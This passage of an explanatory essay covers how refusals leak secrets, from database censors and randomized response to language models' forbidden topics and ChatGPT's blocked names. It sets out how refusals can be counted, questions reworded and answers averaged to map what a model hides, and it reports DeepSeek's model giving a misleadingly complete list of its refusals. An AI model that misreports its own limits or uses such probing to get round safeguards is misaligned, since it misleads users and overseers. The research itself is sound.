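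With the extra refusal, the employer would have got the same reply if the database had recorded only that the applicant had one disease or the other.

Sometimes even knowing an answer is incriminating. Biskup and Weibert's *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation* describes Jim, who is supposed to be doing housework but secretly goes to watch his football team. He mustn't let his wife find out that he knows the result, because that would show that he went. Refusing to discuss the match may also give him away. Under the paper's policies, a database's owner can therefore protect both the answer and the fact that the database has one.

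### Why three extra refusals are enough

To prove that their censor is safe, Biskup and Weibert imagine a second database containing only the statements in the log. The censor never lets the log imply a potential secret, so the second database doesn't imply one either. It would also have produced the same replies. The log contains every "yes" or "no" that the real database gave. Where the censor refused, the second database has no answer, and the three extra refusals ensure that the censor would have refused there too. The questioner therefore can't rule out that the second database is the real one.

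They also prove that the censor can't use fewer refusals. In each of the two middle rows of the table, one refusal protects a secret, but it would reveal the true answer without a second refusal. In the top row, two refusals protect secrets, but without a third the employer could make the inference about infectious diseases.

*Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) makes the top row less restrictive by splitting it into cases. The censor checks whether it would be harmful for the questioner to learn that the database has an answer. If not, the database can say it does not know when it has no answer. The log then has to record what each refusal reveals, much as Lu and colleagues' auditor did for statistics.

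### What a safe refusal can still reveal

The proof shows only that the questioner can't be certain. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 have cancer on record, 880 are recorded as free of it, and 20 have a gap in their records. If the first question is about cancer, the censor in the table refuses to answer for the 100 and the 20, so a refusal raises the probability of recorded cancer from 10% to 83%. If only two records had gaps and 100 still showed cancer, it would rise to 98%. The proof holds in both cases because the refusal could still be due to a gap, but an employer can reject an applicant without being certain.

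The 2005 presentation also shows an alternative in which the censor refuses when the truth is "yes" or "no", and says it does not know when the record has a gap. It would then refuse to answer for 980 applicants, and a refusal would raise the probability of cancer only to about 10.2%. But 880 healthy people would lose an answer that could have helped them.

Biskup and Weibert measure how cooperative a censor is by counting the extra refusals in its table. The two versions are equal on that measure, with one extra refusal each in this row. In practice, one of those refusals affects 20 people and the other affects 880, and the version that refuses less often also reveals far more.

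### Lying instead of refusing

The main drawback of refusing is that the questioner always notices. In 1995, Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian proposed that the censor lie instead, giving a harmless false answer whenever the true one would be harmful.

This works until every possible answer is harmful. Suppose a database has no gaps and an applicant has cancer. The employer asks whether the applicant has AIDS or cancer, and the censor truthfully says "yes". When the employer then asks about cancer, a truthful "yes" reveals cancer, and a false "no" implies AIDS, which is also on the list. Biskup and Weibert call this a "hopeless situation". It can also happen in a database with gaps, if "I don't know" would be harmful too.

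To avoid this, the liar has to lie earlier, when the employer asks about "AIDS or cancer". It must protect each secret and also every statement that at least one of the secrets is true. If the list covers cancer in each of 1,000 employees, the liar can't admit that anybody in the company has cancer. The proof for this method also requires that the questioner doesn't already know that somebody does. If the questioner has heard about a collection for a colleague with cancer, the guarantee could fail, even if nobody knows which colleague it was for.

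The other drawback is that users can't rely on the answers. Biskup and Weibert give the example of a hospital, where doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication. A censor that only refuses may be unhelpful, but every answer it gives is true according to the database.

Besides having these drawbacks, lying gives surprisingly little protection against a questioner who knows the rules. If only a "yes" would be harmful, the lying censor in the 2005 presentation answers "I don't know" in exactly the cases where the honest censor refuses. Someone who has the list and the table can treat that "I don't know" as a refusal and reach the same 83%. Lying protects better against people who don't know that the database lies.

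### Which method is better

Biskup (2000), in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, showed that when the questioner doesn't know which facts are protected as secrecies, refusing can provide more useful answers than lying while keeping the same secrets. A secrecy is a stricter kind of secret, in which the system protects both a statement and its opposite. For example, an employer must not learn whether an applicant is male.

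A questioner who doesn't have the list can't tell whether "yes" or "no" would have been the harmful reply, so the censor needs fewer extra refusals. A database that lies still has to keep its answers consistent. Biskup's result favors refusal only while the list stays unknown, and people can learn something about a list from the refusals.

If the questioner knows the list, the honest censor has to withhold harmless answers, and the liar has to protect combinations of secrets. In *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, Biskup and Bonatti (2002) compared these two methods and a combination of them in a common framework. The combined censor lies if a harmless lie is available, and refuses only if every answer would be harmful.

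With the combined method, the database can truthfully say that an applicant has AIDS or cancer. If the employer then asks which one, the database refuses whatever the truth is, so the refusal reveals nothing new. The censor no longer has to deny that anyone in the company is ill. Biskup and Bonatti proved that the method is safe when the questioner knows the list, and showed that it can give more useful answers than lying or refusing alone.

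It still lies, though. If the employer asks about cancer first, the censor falsely answers "no". It then has to answer "no" to "AIDS or cancer" as well. A truthful "yes" would have been harmless before the first lie, but it would now suggest that the applicant has AIDS.

The combination is also harder to extend to questioners who don't know the list. Weibert's dissertation, *A framework for inference control in incomplete logic databases* (2008), found that the rules of thumb used to build the other censors couldn't produce a suitable one for that case.

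### Rules about what the questioner may know

More recent work has focused on describing secrets more precisely. Cima, Lembo and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies*, give the example of a hospital that wants to hide who its patients are. The usual kind of rule would hide the fact that the hospital has any patients, which is absurd. Their rules refer to what the questioner knows, so the hospital can admit that it has patients without naming them.

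A rule can also set a condition. For example, a questioner who knows that somebody is a patient must also know that this person has consented to disclosure. Another rule lets an advertiser learn a customer's name or date of birth, but not both.

There may be several equally good ways to obey such a rule. One censor could release the name and another the date of birth. A censor is optimal if it can't release anything more without breaking the rules. To avoid choosing arbitrarily between optimal censors, Cima and colleagues release only the answers that all of them would allow. In this case they release neither the name nor the date of birth.

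They found that this is safe for simple questions but can fail for questions containing "or". Under the advertiser's rule, suppose the advertiser asks whether a customer is called Ann, whether she was born on 3 May, and whether at least one of these is true. If the database contains both facts, every optimal censor releases one of them, so the censors all answer "yes" to the third question. But they disagree about the first two, so the system confirms neither. If the database had contained only one of the facts, no rule would have applied and the system would have confirmed it. The advertiser can therefore conclude that both are true. Their remedy is to answer only from the statements that all the optimal censors have in common, which means the system won't confirm the "or" either.

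Safety in this work usually means indistinguishability, which requires a database with secrets to give the same answers as some database without secrets. Cima, Lembo and colleagues (2025), in *Indistinguishability in controlled query evaluation over prioritized description logic ontologies*, show that a censor can obey its rules, release as much as possible and still fail this test. Suppose the only rule is to hide that Ann has cancer, and she is the only patient who does. The censor removes her name but still confirms that somebody has cancer. The questioner asks about all the other patients, gets no confirmation for any of them, and concludes that Ann has cancer.

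This inference works because every record in that version of the database has a name. The 2024 paper allows records of unnamed people, so "somebody has cancer" could refer to one of them. The 2025 paper instead restricts the censor to releasing facts about named individuals, so the censor can't say that "somebody" has cancer unless it can say who.

Safety also takes computing time, because nobody has a fast general method for finding the answers that all optimal censors allow in a large database. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies*, a plain-language account by the same researchers, explains that the problem becomes manageable if the rules don't lead back to each other in a circle. The system can then translate each question into an ordinary database query. Bonatti, Cima and colleagues instead used a censor that takes past questions into account and puts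 off altering answers for as long as possible. Under the advertiser's rule, such a censor could release whichever fact the advertiser asked for first.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes something like the Glomar response for AI agents that keep records between conversations. Where the policy requires it, an agent would give the same reply whether it has no relevant records or isn't allowed to share them. A reply such as "I have nothing I can share" would be true in both cases.

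### What the proofs take for granted

All these methods require somebody to specify the secrets in advance. A hospital can protect every patient's diagnosis without knowing who is ill, because it can specify diagnoses as a category. It would be much harder to list the dangerous facts in a field that nobody has explored yet. If the owners listed only the facts they knew to be dangerous, the list would leak the location of those facts to anyone who read it.

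The proofs also require the censor to determine by exact logic whether the log implies a secret, which Biskup and Weibert acknowledge isn't always possible. In first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some", a program can confirm that a secret follows from the log but may run forever if the secret doesn't follow. Their examples use a simpler logic that avoids this problem. An oracle that answers in ordinary prose would be even harder to check, because its answers can hint at things without strictly implying them.

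The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the log contains everything relevant that the questioner knows. *A Confidentiality Model for Ontologies* gives an example in which the secret is that John is a cancer patient. The system reveals John's social security number, and also that an anonymous "user123" has the same number and is a cancer patient. If the system has no rule that each number belongs to only one person, it can't deduce that John is user123 and treats the secret as safe, though almost any human reader would see the connection immediately.

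The owner could add the missing rule, but would also have to think of every other rule like it. Some of the questioner's knowledge may come from public databases that the owner has never seen, and the paper warns that attackers could automate the process of combining them. In *A False Sense of Security*, Bonatti criticizes the field for often saying too little about who the attacker is. A proof that a questioner can't deduce a secret holds only if the questioner knows nothing beyond what is in the log.

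## Refusing harmless questions as cover

Biskup and Weibert's censor needs a log and exact logic, which nobody has in an ordinary conversation, but people who want to keep a secret without lying face the same problem. Some users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, have proposed a rule much like the salary auditor's, where people decide whether to refuse without considering the true answer.

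### A rule for people who won't lie

*Glomarization FAQ* (2023), a LessWrong post named after the CIA's Glomar response, describes its writer's policy of refusing any question if one of its possible answers would be worth hiding, whether or not that answer is true. In the post's example, a man's only crime is urinating in public. The police ask him about murder, robbery and drug dealing, and he truthfully denies them. If he then refuses to discuss public urination, they know he did it. To keep the secret without lying, he has to refuse to discuss any crime at all.

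Someone who refuses harmless questions as cover also has to start before he has anything to hide. If he denied every crime until he committed one and then refused to answer, the police could date the crime by the change in his replies. The writer therefore wanted a public record that the policy existed in 2023, before anyone asked the questions it was meant for.

The FAQ allows exceptions when the writer would lose too much by refusing. Suppose the writer wins a million-dollar lottery that is closed to Canadians, and has to give an address to collect the prize. A Canadian would lose a little privacy by answering, but anyone else would gain a million dollars, so the writer answers. The writer has weighed every answer that might be true, so the decision to reply doesn't depend on which one is. Someone who knew the writer's priorities could predict that decision, so the policy is simulatable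 even with its exceptions.

In a 2024 addendum, the writer admits that the hard part is following the rule. They had sometimes told the truth in the heat of the moment, and they suggest saying, when this happens, that the refusals should have started earlier, then dropping the subject. This could easily backfire, because if somebody chats freely until one particular question stops them, the listener can guess which question mattered.

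### Too many things to hide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *Meta-Honesty* that nobody can consistently refuse harmless questions as cover. Suppose he hid a fugitive marijuana seller from federal agents last night, and a friend casually asks what he was doing. Refusing to answer gives nothing away only if he would also refuse after an ordinary night. But so many "counterfactual selves", versions of him in other possible situations, would have something to hide that he could never answer anything if he covered for them all.

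His second objection is that the agents at his door won't have heard of his policy. If they assume that innocent people would answer, they will take his refusal as a sign of guilt, however consistent he has been with his friends.

Yudkowsky accepts that the rule works for some narrow subjects, such as whether a submarine carries nuclear weapons or whether he wrote something published anonymously. These questions have only two answers, and everyone can see why one of them might be sensitive. Many questions for an oracle are more like "What did you do last night?", which has thousands of possible answers. If someone asks what happens when two chemicals are heated together, the answer could be anything from nothing to a poison gas, so a strict version of the rule would prevent the oracle from answering much of chemistry. The FAQ's cost-benefit test could allow some of these questions, but somebody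 would have to estimate how likely the worst answer was without relying on the true one.

Another LessWrong post, *Consistent Glomarization should be feasible*, replies that people can add an escape clause to every answer. For example, someone asked whether they got an early night can say that either they did or they would rather not discuss the evening. This answer is true whether or not they have something to hide, and it keeps the conversation going.

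This works fairly well among friends. If the speaker has something to hide one night in a hundred, the first half of the sentence is true on the other 99. An oracle would need a plausible first half for each dangerous question, such as "Either this mixture is inert, or I don't want to tell you." The whole sentence would be true, but anyone who relied on the first half could get hurt. Users would also have to doubt every harmless answer slightly, which is the main drawback of the lying databases too.

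*Privacy, Honesty, Imperfect Glomarizing* presents normal conversation, honesty and privacy as three goals of which people can fully have only two. People who want normal conversations have to refuse imperfectly, so they must give up some honesty or some privacy. One commenter gives the example of a parent whose son might be embarrassed about learning the guitar. To refuse perfectly, the parent would have to refuse to discuss the guitar, the piano, karate and anything else the boy might be learning.

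### MIRI's unpublished research

An organization can keep quiet more easily than a friend can, since nobody expects it to chat. Some public bodies still owe people answers. In *Secrecy Creep*, Koningisor (2021) asks whether the Pennsylvania State Police should be allowed to add a Glomar response to every reply to a records request. MIRI, a nonprofit, had more freedom. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that the institute would keep most of its results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

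One reason was that MIRI couldn't tell which of its ideas were dangerous. It was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to make AI safe, and Soares thought the results might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computers any faster, so a result like that would be safe to spread widely. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of programs that can. A result like that might help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Finding out which kind a result was could take years, so the staff treated many ideas as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless".

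The other reasons had less to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, writing papers took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed ideas. Researchers also reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. When they expected to share their work, they had avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through.

The policy helps hide where the dangerous ideas were, though Soares didn't present it that way. If an institute publishes everything except what it considers dangerous, a missing paper suggests a dangerous result, but if it withholds research by default, the missing work might be dangerous, unfinished or not worth writing up. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy applied to its research overall. Outsiders still had a rough idea of where to look, because Soares had described the general research directions, including a search for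 new foundations for optimization that would be easier to understand and control.

He expected the drawbacks to be "substantial". MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money, and would be less able to help people working on the same problems elsewhere. It could accept these drawbacks because it hoped to be useful later, once its ideas were clearer. An oracle is useful only through its answers, so it can't refuse to answer by default.

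### Warner's spinner

An oracle could refuse a random share of harmless questions. The LessWrong post *What's the name for that plausible deniability thing* describes refusing "some random sample of totally normal questions" so that a refusal doesn't itself reveal information. Survey statisticians have used a similar method since the 1960s.

People often lie to interviewers about embarrassing subjects or refuse to answer. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed giving each person a spinner that points to group A or group B with known probabilities. The person spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to the group they belong to.

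Suppose 10% of people belong to the embarrassing group, A, and the spinner points to A three times in four. Then 30% of people will say "yes": 7.5% who are in A and whose spinner pointed to A, and 22.5% who are in B and whose spinner pointed to B. A "yes" raises the probability that someone is in A from 10% to only 25%. But the interviewer can still work out the size of the group. If nobody were in A, 25% would say "yes", and if everybody were, 75% would. The actual 30% is a tenth of the way from 25% to 75%, so a tenth of the people are in A.

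This method requires a larger survey. Warner calculated that if half the population were in A, this spinner would require about 400 people to match the precision of 100 truthful direct answers. If the spinner were equally likely to point to either letter, the replies would contain no information, however many people took part.

In *An Improved Randomized Response Strategy*, Mangat (1994) changed the procedure so that everyone in the embarrassing group says "yes" and only the others use a randomizing device, which makes some of them say "yes" too. An oracle with cover refusals similarly refuses every dangerous question and a random share of the harmless ones, so a refusal corresponds to a "yes". A "no" in Mangat's survey proves that the person is outside the group, which he assumed nobody would mind revealing.

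Surveys use these methods to hide individuals while revealing totals. The oracle's owners would like to hide both.

### The price of a cover refusal

In the example of 1,000 questions, ten have dangerous answers, all in one topic of 100 questions. The oracle now refuses those ten and a share r of the 990 harmless ones, chosen by the toss of a weighted coin. After a single refusal, Bayes' rule gives:

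| Share of harmless questions refused (r) | Harmless questions refused | Probability of danger after one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | about 10 | about 50% |
| 10% | 99 | about 9% |
| 50% | 495 | about 2% |

The first ten harmless refusals are a bargain, because they halve the probability. Getting from 9% to 2% takes almost 400 more.

Before any reply, the odds that a question is dangerous are 1 to 99. A refusal multiplies them by 1/r, so with r at 10% they become 10 to 99. If only one question in 100,000 were dangerous, a refusal under the same policy would raise the probability to about one in 10,000. If one in five were dangerous, it would raise it to about 71%. Cover refusals therefore work best when dangerous questions are rare. Current chatbots refuse some harmless questions by mistake, which gives them a little unplanned cover.

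*Glomarization FAQ* also considers random refusal. If the writer robs banks on 1% of days and the rest are innocent, it suggests refusing to discuss 2% of days, or 10% to be extra safe. Those percentages include the robbery days, so they correspond to values of r of about 1% and 9%. At 2%, half of the refusals conceal a robbery, so a detective who knows the policy would have good reason to keep investigating after hearing one. At 10%, one refusal in ten conceals a robbery.

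Whether even odds are good enough depends on what the questioner plans to do. A commenter on *Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* argues that a little uncertainty is enough, because it leaves the questioner without usable proof. That might satisfy someone worried about a trial. But a poisoner needs only a short list of things to try, and a list where half the entries work would be very useful.

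The FAQ acknowledges that someone who counts the refusals can also put an upper limit on how often the writer has something to hide. If they know r as well, they can estimate the actual frequency with Mangat's formula. The oracle with r at 10% refuses 109 of its 1,000 questions, or 10.9%. Subtracting the 10% it would refuse if nothing were dangerous leaves 0.9%, and dividing that by the 90% of harmless questions it answers gives 1%, the true base rate of dangerous questions.

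### Asking again

The table covers a questioner who asks only once. If the oracle makes a new random choice each time and r is 10%, a harmless question has a 1% chance of being refused twice. About ten of the 990 harmless questions would be refused twice, along with all ten dangerous ones, so the probability of danger after two refusals is about 50%. After three it is about 91%. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (Lee and Smith, 2021) gives the general rule that each independent refusal multiplies the odds by the same factor.

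Repeated surveys have the same weakness. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a simple survey method in which people toss coins in secret to decide how to answer, and tell the truth 75% of the time. The randomness protects someone who answers only once. But if someone answers the same question 100 times and says "yes" 75 times, the chance that the truth is "no" is about one in 700 billion trillion.

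Their remedy is to draw the random reply once, store it and base every later report on it. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) describes this approach, called memoization, as a defense against "averaging attacks", in which an adversary combines many random replies to recover the truth. An oracle could toss one coin for each question and remember the result. Asking the same question a hundred times would then produce a hundred refusals, and the probability would stay at 9%.

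The questioner can get around this by changing the question slightly. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that a stored reply gives full protection only if the truth stays the same or its changes are unrelated to each other. Their extreme example is a survey that asks people their age in days. The true answer changes daily, so each day needs a new random reply, and after enough days the replies together reveal the person's age. A reworded question poses the same problem for an oracle, because the wording is new but the answer is almost identical.

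To apply its remembered coin, the oracle has to recognize that a translation into French, a question about the last step of a recipe and a request for a story about a chemist may all be ways to get the same information. It can't do this perfectly. Even in sufficiently expressive formal query languages, no program can always tell whether two questions are equivalent. Suppose the oracle recognizes nine rewordings in ten and tosses a new coin for the tenth. If it refuses the original question and then fifty rewordings, the probability that the question is dangerous still rises from 9% to over 90%.

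### Counting refusals by topic

Remembering each coin flip doesn't help against somebody who asks different questions about the same subject. With r at 10%, the oracle refuses about ten of the 100 questions in each of the nine harmless topics. In the dangerous topic it refuses about 19: the ten dangerous questions and about nine of the other 90.

The number of refusals in a harmless topic varies by chance, with a standard deviation of three. The dangerous topic's 19 refusals are three standard deviations above the average for the others, and a harmless topic would reach 19 less than once in 200 tries. A questioner who has asked all 1,000 questions can therefore be fairly sure which topic is dangerous and ignore the 90 or so refusals elsewhere. Ten of the 19 remaining refusals are for dangerous questions, so the probability that any given one is has risen from 9% to about 53%, even though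 the oracle has withheld 99 harmless answers.

Lee and Smith studied this kind of leak between related records. In their example, sensors in an office building detect when a room is occupied. One application uses the data to determine when people usually arrive, so it can control the lights. Another uses it to measure how much of the working day a room is in use. Some of this information is private, and if the system withholds one of these facts about a person, the other is often more likely to be sensitive too. The two applications can also compare what they have received.

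Their formula implies that each refusal by the oracle gives away little. If r is 10%, refusing one question raises the probability that another question on the same topic is dangerous from 1% to about 1.7%. The questioner becomes nearly certain about the topic by collecting many refusals.

Refusing more harmless questions weakens the signal. With r at 50%, the dangerous topic has about 55 refusals and each of the others about 50, a gap of only one standard deviation, which could easily be luck. But this assumes only 100 questions per topic. If each topic had 10,000 questions, and 1,000 of those in the dangerous topic were dangerous, the expected numbers would be 5,500 and 5,000, a gap of ten standard deviations. People can think of any number of questions about a real subject, so anyone with enough time can find the dangerous topic unless the oracle refuses almost everything or its owners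 choose the cover refusals less randomly.

The owners could, for example, refuse exactly 19 questions in every topic. They would then be refusing 180 harmless questions, and a refused question would have only about a 5% chance of being dangerous, even after someone had asked all 1,000. But the questioner could still sort the refusals another way, perhaps by ingredient or equipment. If the dangerous questions all involved the same solvent, that solvent would stand out among the refusals, and the owners can't balance the numbers for every category a questioner might think of.

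The oracle could also refuse all questions on the dangerous topic and all questions on one harmless topic chosen at random. This would withhold 190 harmless answers, and a refused question would again have a 5% chance of being dangerous. Rewording a question wouldn't help the questioner if the oracle could still recognize the topic, and counting refusals would show only that one of the two topics was dangerous. However, only people working in those two fields would lose answers, and those in the harmless field would get none at all, just to protect a secret in the other field.

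### What differential privacy can promise

Differential privacy, the framework the Census Bureau uses to add noise to its statistics, can limit how much one refusal reveals. It compares the probability of a given reply in two possible worlds that differ in one record. The ratio of the two probabilities, taken either way, must not exceed a fixed limit, e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy.

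Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues (2017), in *One-sided Differential Privacy*, adapted this to databases in which only some records are sensitive. They were worried about what they call an exclusion attack. Suppose a building's tracking system will reveal where anyone is unless they are in the smokers' lounge. If Alice asks where Bob is and the system refuses to answer or returns nothing, she learns that he is in the lounge.

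Their remedy is to withhold every sensitive record and a random share, r, of the others. Cover refusals work the same way. They set r to e^−ε, so a refusal multiplies the odds that a record is sensitive by at most e^ε, or 1/r, whatever the questioner believed about that record beforehand. ε is about 2.3 when r is 10% and about 0.7 when r is 50%.

Stronger guarantees require withholding more harmless records. The method releases about 63% of them with ε at 1, but only about 9.5% with ε at 0.1. To keep a refusal from raising the odds that a question was dangerous by more than about a tenth, an oracle would have to refuse about nine out of ten harmless questions.

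Doudalis and colleagues found that the missing records often did little harm to statistical work, because the remaining records were a random sample. A program trained on the surviving traces of people's movements around a university building was nearly as accurate as one trained on the full data. This doesn't carry over well to an oracle, because someone who needs to know whether a particular drug is safe for a child can't rely on a random sample of answers about other drugs.

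The limit also assumes that the records are independent, but dangerous questions on the same topic are not. In the paper's extreme case, an adversary knows that the records are either all sensitive or all harmless. Even a noisy count of the harmless ones will then probably reveal which. If the oracle tosses a separate coin for each related question, the guarantee for the whole series gets weaker with each one, because the values of ε add up.

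The guarantee is "one-sided" because it limits what people can learn from a refusal but not what they can learn from an answer. With r at 10%, the oracle answers a harmless question 90% of the time and never answers a dangerous one, so an answer proves that the question was harmless. No finite ε can cover answers as well as refusals, because no multiple of zero reaches 90%.

The oracle could get a finite limit in both directions by refusing everything or by sometimes answering dangerous questions. To keep both ratios within ten while refusing 10% of harmless questions, it would have to answer at least 9% of the dangerous ones, so it would reveal about one of the ten recipes on average. It could avoid this by giving false answers, but that would be lying.

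Most owners would presumably prefer the one-sided guarantee, since they don't mind people knowing that a harmless question is harmless. But that knowledge helps an adversary search for the dangerous ones. With r at 10%, an adversary who asks all 1,000 questions can cross off 891 of them and investigate the other 109. With r at 50%, they can still cross off 495.

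## Language models whose forbidden topics were listed from outside

The adversary in that example had a list of all 1,000 questions, but nobody has such a list for a language model. AI companies publish broad categories of what their models refuse, but most keep the training behind those refusals secret, and even the developers may not know everything a model has learned to avoid. Researchers and ordinary users have therefore tried to list the forbidden topics themselves.

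Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, set out to find every topic a model refuses to discuss, without knowing anything about its training. Their program collects suspected topics from the model and checks them one at a time. The model writes six requests about each topic, and the topic counts as forbidden if the model refuses at least half of them.

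They first tested the program on Tulu-3-8B, a small model whose developers have published its safety training data, which cover 36 topics. According to the abstract, the program found 31 of these within 1,000 prompts, but the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30. The lower count matches the reported recall (the share of the true list that a search finds) of 0.83. Asking the model directly what it wouldn't discuss did almost as well, with a recall of 0.77, and took fewer prompts.

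Both methods found all 16 harm-related topics, which fell under headings such as malicious uses, misinformation and privacy. Most of the topics they missed were odd rather than dangerous, such as requests for the model to share a dream. The methods therefore recovered the part of Tulu-3's list that an oracle's owners would most want to hide. But this revealed little, since anyone who has used a chatbot could guess that it won't help with fraud.

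### DeepSeek's political topics

Simply asking did much worse on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama-3.3-70B that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason before answering. The program found that this model refused to discuss Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang, human rights, protests, China's political system, the COVID-19 pandemic, sensitive historical events and censorship itself. The original Llama model and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 discussed all of these topics.

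When the researchers repeatedly asked DeepSeek's model what it refused, they got the usual subjects, such as weapons and fraud, but none of the political ones. That is worse than getting no list, because the answer looked complete, and anyone who relied on it would have thought the model refused much the same things as its American counterparts.

Asking a model which topics it refuses to discuss works only if it can describe its own refusals and will do so. A model that has learned to avoid a subject may also avoid naming it, though Rager and colleagues didn't establish that this was the reason. An oracle's owners could also train it never to recite its list of forbidden topics. But as long as its refusals are visible, people can rebuild the list by trying one topic after another.

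DeepSeek normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in a sample of 300 replies, half of them refusals, it left the reasoning blank in 96% of the refusals. Blank reasoning was still an unreliable sign of a refusal, because only 60% of the replies that had it were refusals. The others included short, harmless answers and long ones that followed the Chinese government's official position. In the long answers, the blank could hint that a subject was sensitive even though the model had answered.

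*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) reports that newer models often deflect a question or give a state-aligned answer instead of openly refusing, so a count of refusals misses some of the censorship.

The program also found censorship that a model's own developer had missed. The AI company Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek's model to remove the political censorship, and the company's own tests had shown that this worked. Rager and colleagues got the same result with the full version, but a compressed version, which needs less computing power, still refused most of the political topics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service had been running the compressed version, and Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

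Nobody at Perplexity had chosen those refusals. Rager and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a refusal the developers intended from one that arose by accident in training, so finding a forbidden topic this way doesn't prove that anyone judged it dangerous.

The researchers compared DeepSeek's list with published accounts of what the Chinese government censors. The refusals revealed a good deal about how DeepSeek's model behaves but nothing new about Tibet or the Tiananmen Square protests, and anyone could look up the missing answers.

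### Six names that stopped ChatGPT

In December 2024, users worked out which names ChatGPT blocked by trying names and sharing what they found, without any special program. The full list in Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* is David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

The block was easy to notice because it looked nothing like an ordinary refusal. According to one report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT got partway through an answer about David Mayer, then deleted it and showed an error message. 404 Media found that typing one of the blocked names anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, ended the chat. It also counted five threads about David Mayer on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. A polite refusal to discuss private individuals would probably have attracted much less interest.

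A Techdirt reader had reported about a year and a half earlier that ChatGPT broke on one of the names, "Brian Hood". The report came roughly a month after Hood, the Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI, which suggested that the threat was the reason.

The other names were harder to explain. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) noted that a law professor, a Harvard professor, a television news anchor and a mayor didn't appear to have much in common, and suggested that the link might be some privacy rule. Turley, the law professor, had a complaint like Hood's. He said ChatGPT had cited sexual harassment accusations against him that apparently didn't exist.

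Zittrain, the Harvard professor, said that he hadn't asked OpenAI to remove him and didn't know why ChatGPT wouldn't write his name. It would have been natural to assume he had asked, because he had lectured on the right to be forgotten, the legal rule that makes search engines remove some links about people.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" for privacy protection by mistake. If that is true, the name that attracted the most suspicion was blocked by accident. The name's history suggested an even more tempting explanation. A theater professor called David Mayer had lived in Manchester until his death in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the name as an alias, and the professor's family said that the confusion had disrupted his travel, bank payments and academic correspondence for years. OpenAI would not say whether any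 of this was connected with the block.

OpenAI revealed slightly more than it had to in its public statements. It first said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and that the company didn't comment on individual cases. If it had kept to that, nobody could have inferred anything about a particular name from its silence. But it then called the David Mayer block a mistake. The other names stayed blocked after it fixed that one, so readers could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had blocked them on purpose. Similarly, if a weapons designer corrects three of the ten claims in a newspaper article, that suggests the other seven are true.

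When The New York Times asked ChatGPT why it hadn't been able to write David Mayer's name, ChatGPT replied that it wasn't sure, and that it could normally mention any name unless the name was related to something harmful or private. The filter was separate from the model, which probably had no information about it, so asking ChatGPT for its forbidden names would have been useless even if it had answered honestly.

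Filters outside a model can also leak information about how the developers built it. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, found that a filter that stops a model from repeating memorized text can confirm that the text was in the model's training data.

Hood's and Turley's complaints were already public, but the block led more people to read about them, which can itself do harm. Turley objected to being falsely accused by ChatGPT and then "effectively erased" from it once the error came up. The erasure brought the accusation back into the news.

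### Filters that refuse too much

Researchers who want to measure a leak exactly have to know the secret, so they usually plant one. In an early attempt, *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* (Rollings, O'Sullivan and Kulshrestha, 2023) marked some passages as secret and built a filter to protect them. The main program and a second program, which had access only to the secret passages, both answered each question. If the two answers were too similar, the system withheld the main program's answer.

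They measured two kinds of failure: "leakage", when a secret gets out, and "paranoia", when the system withholds a harmless answer. Their filters reduced leakage from 43% to about 25%, with a paranoia rate of 3 or 4%. More questions about secrets led to more leaks, and in the most extreme tests nearly half of the secrets got out.

Rollings and colleagues wanted to minimize paranoia, where the filter withholds harmless answers, and they hoped users wouldn't notice when it had removed something. If users do notice, a little paranoia is useful because the withheld harmless answers serve as cover refusals.

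### Secret words in stories

A model can also give away a secret while writing about something else. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven language models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The 15 words included "violin", "patience" and "copper". A second model, usually a copy of the first, then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Guessing would have been right half the time.

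None of the stories contained the secret word, but the reader chose correctly 79% of the time for Llama 4 and almost as often for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. When the word was "lighthouse", for example, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens.

Choosing between two stories is much easier than naming the secret, so this result doesn't mean that a reader could name 79% of the secrets. In a harder test, the reader had up to 20 attempts to guess the exact word. It succeeded in 14 of 30 trials with Opus and 13 with DeepSeek, but in only one with GPT-5.4 and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

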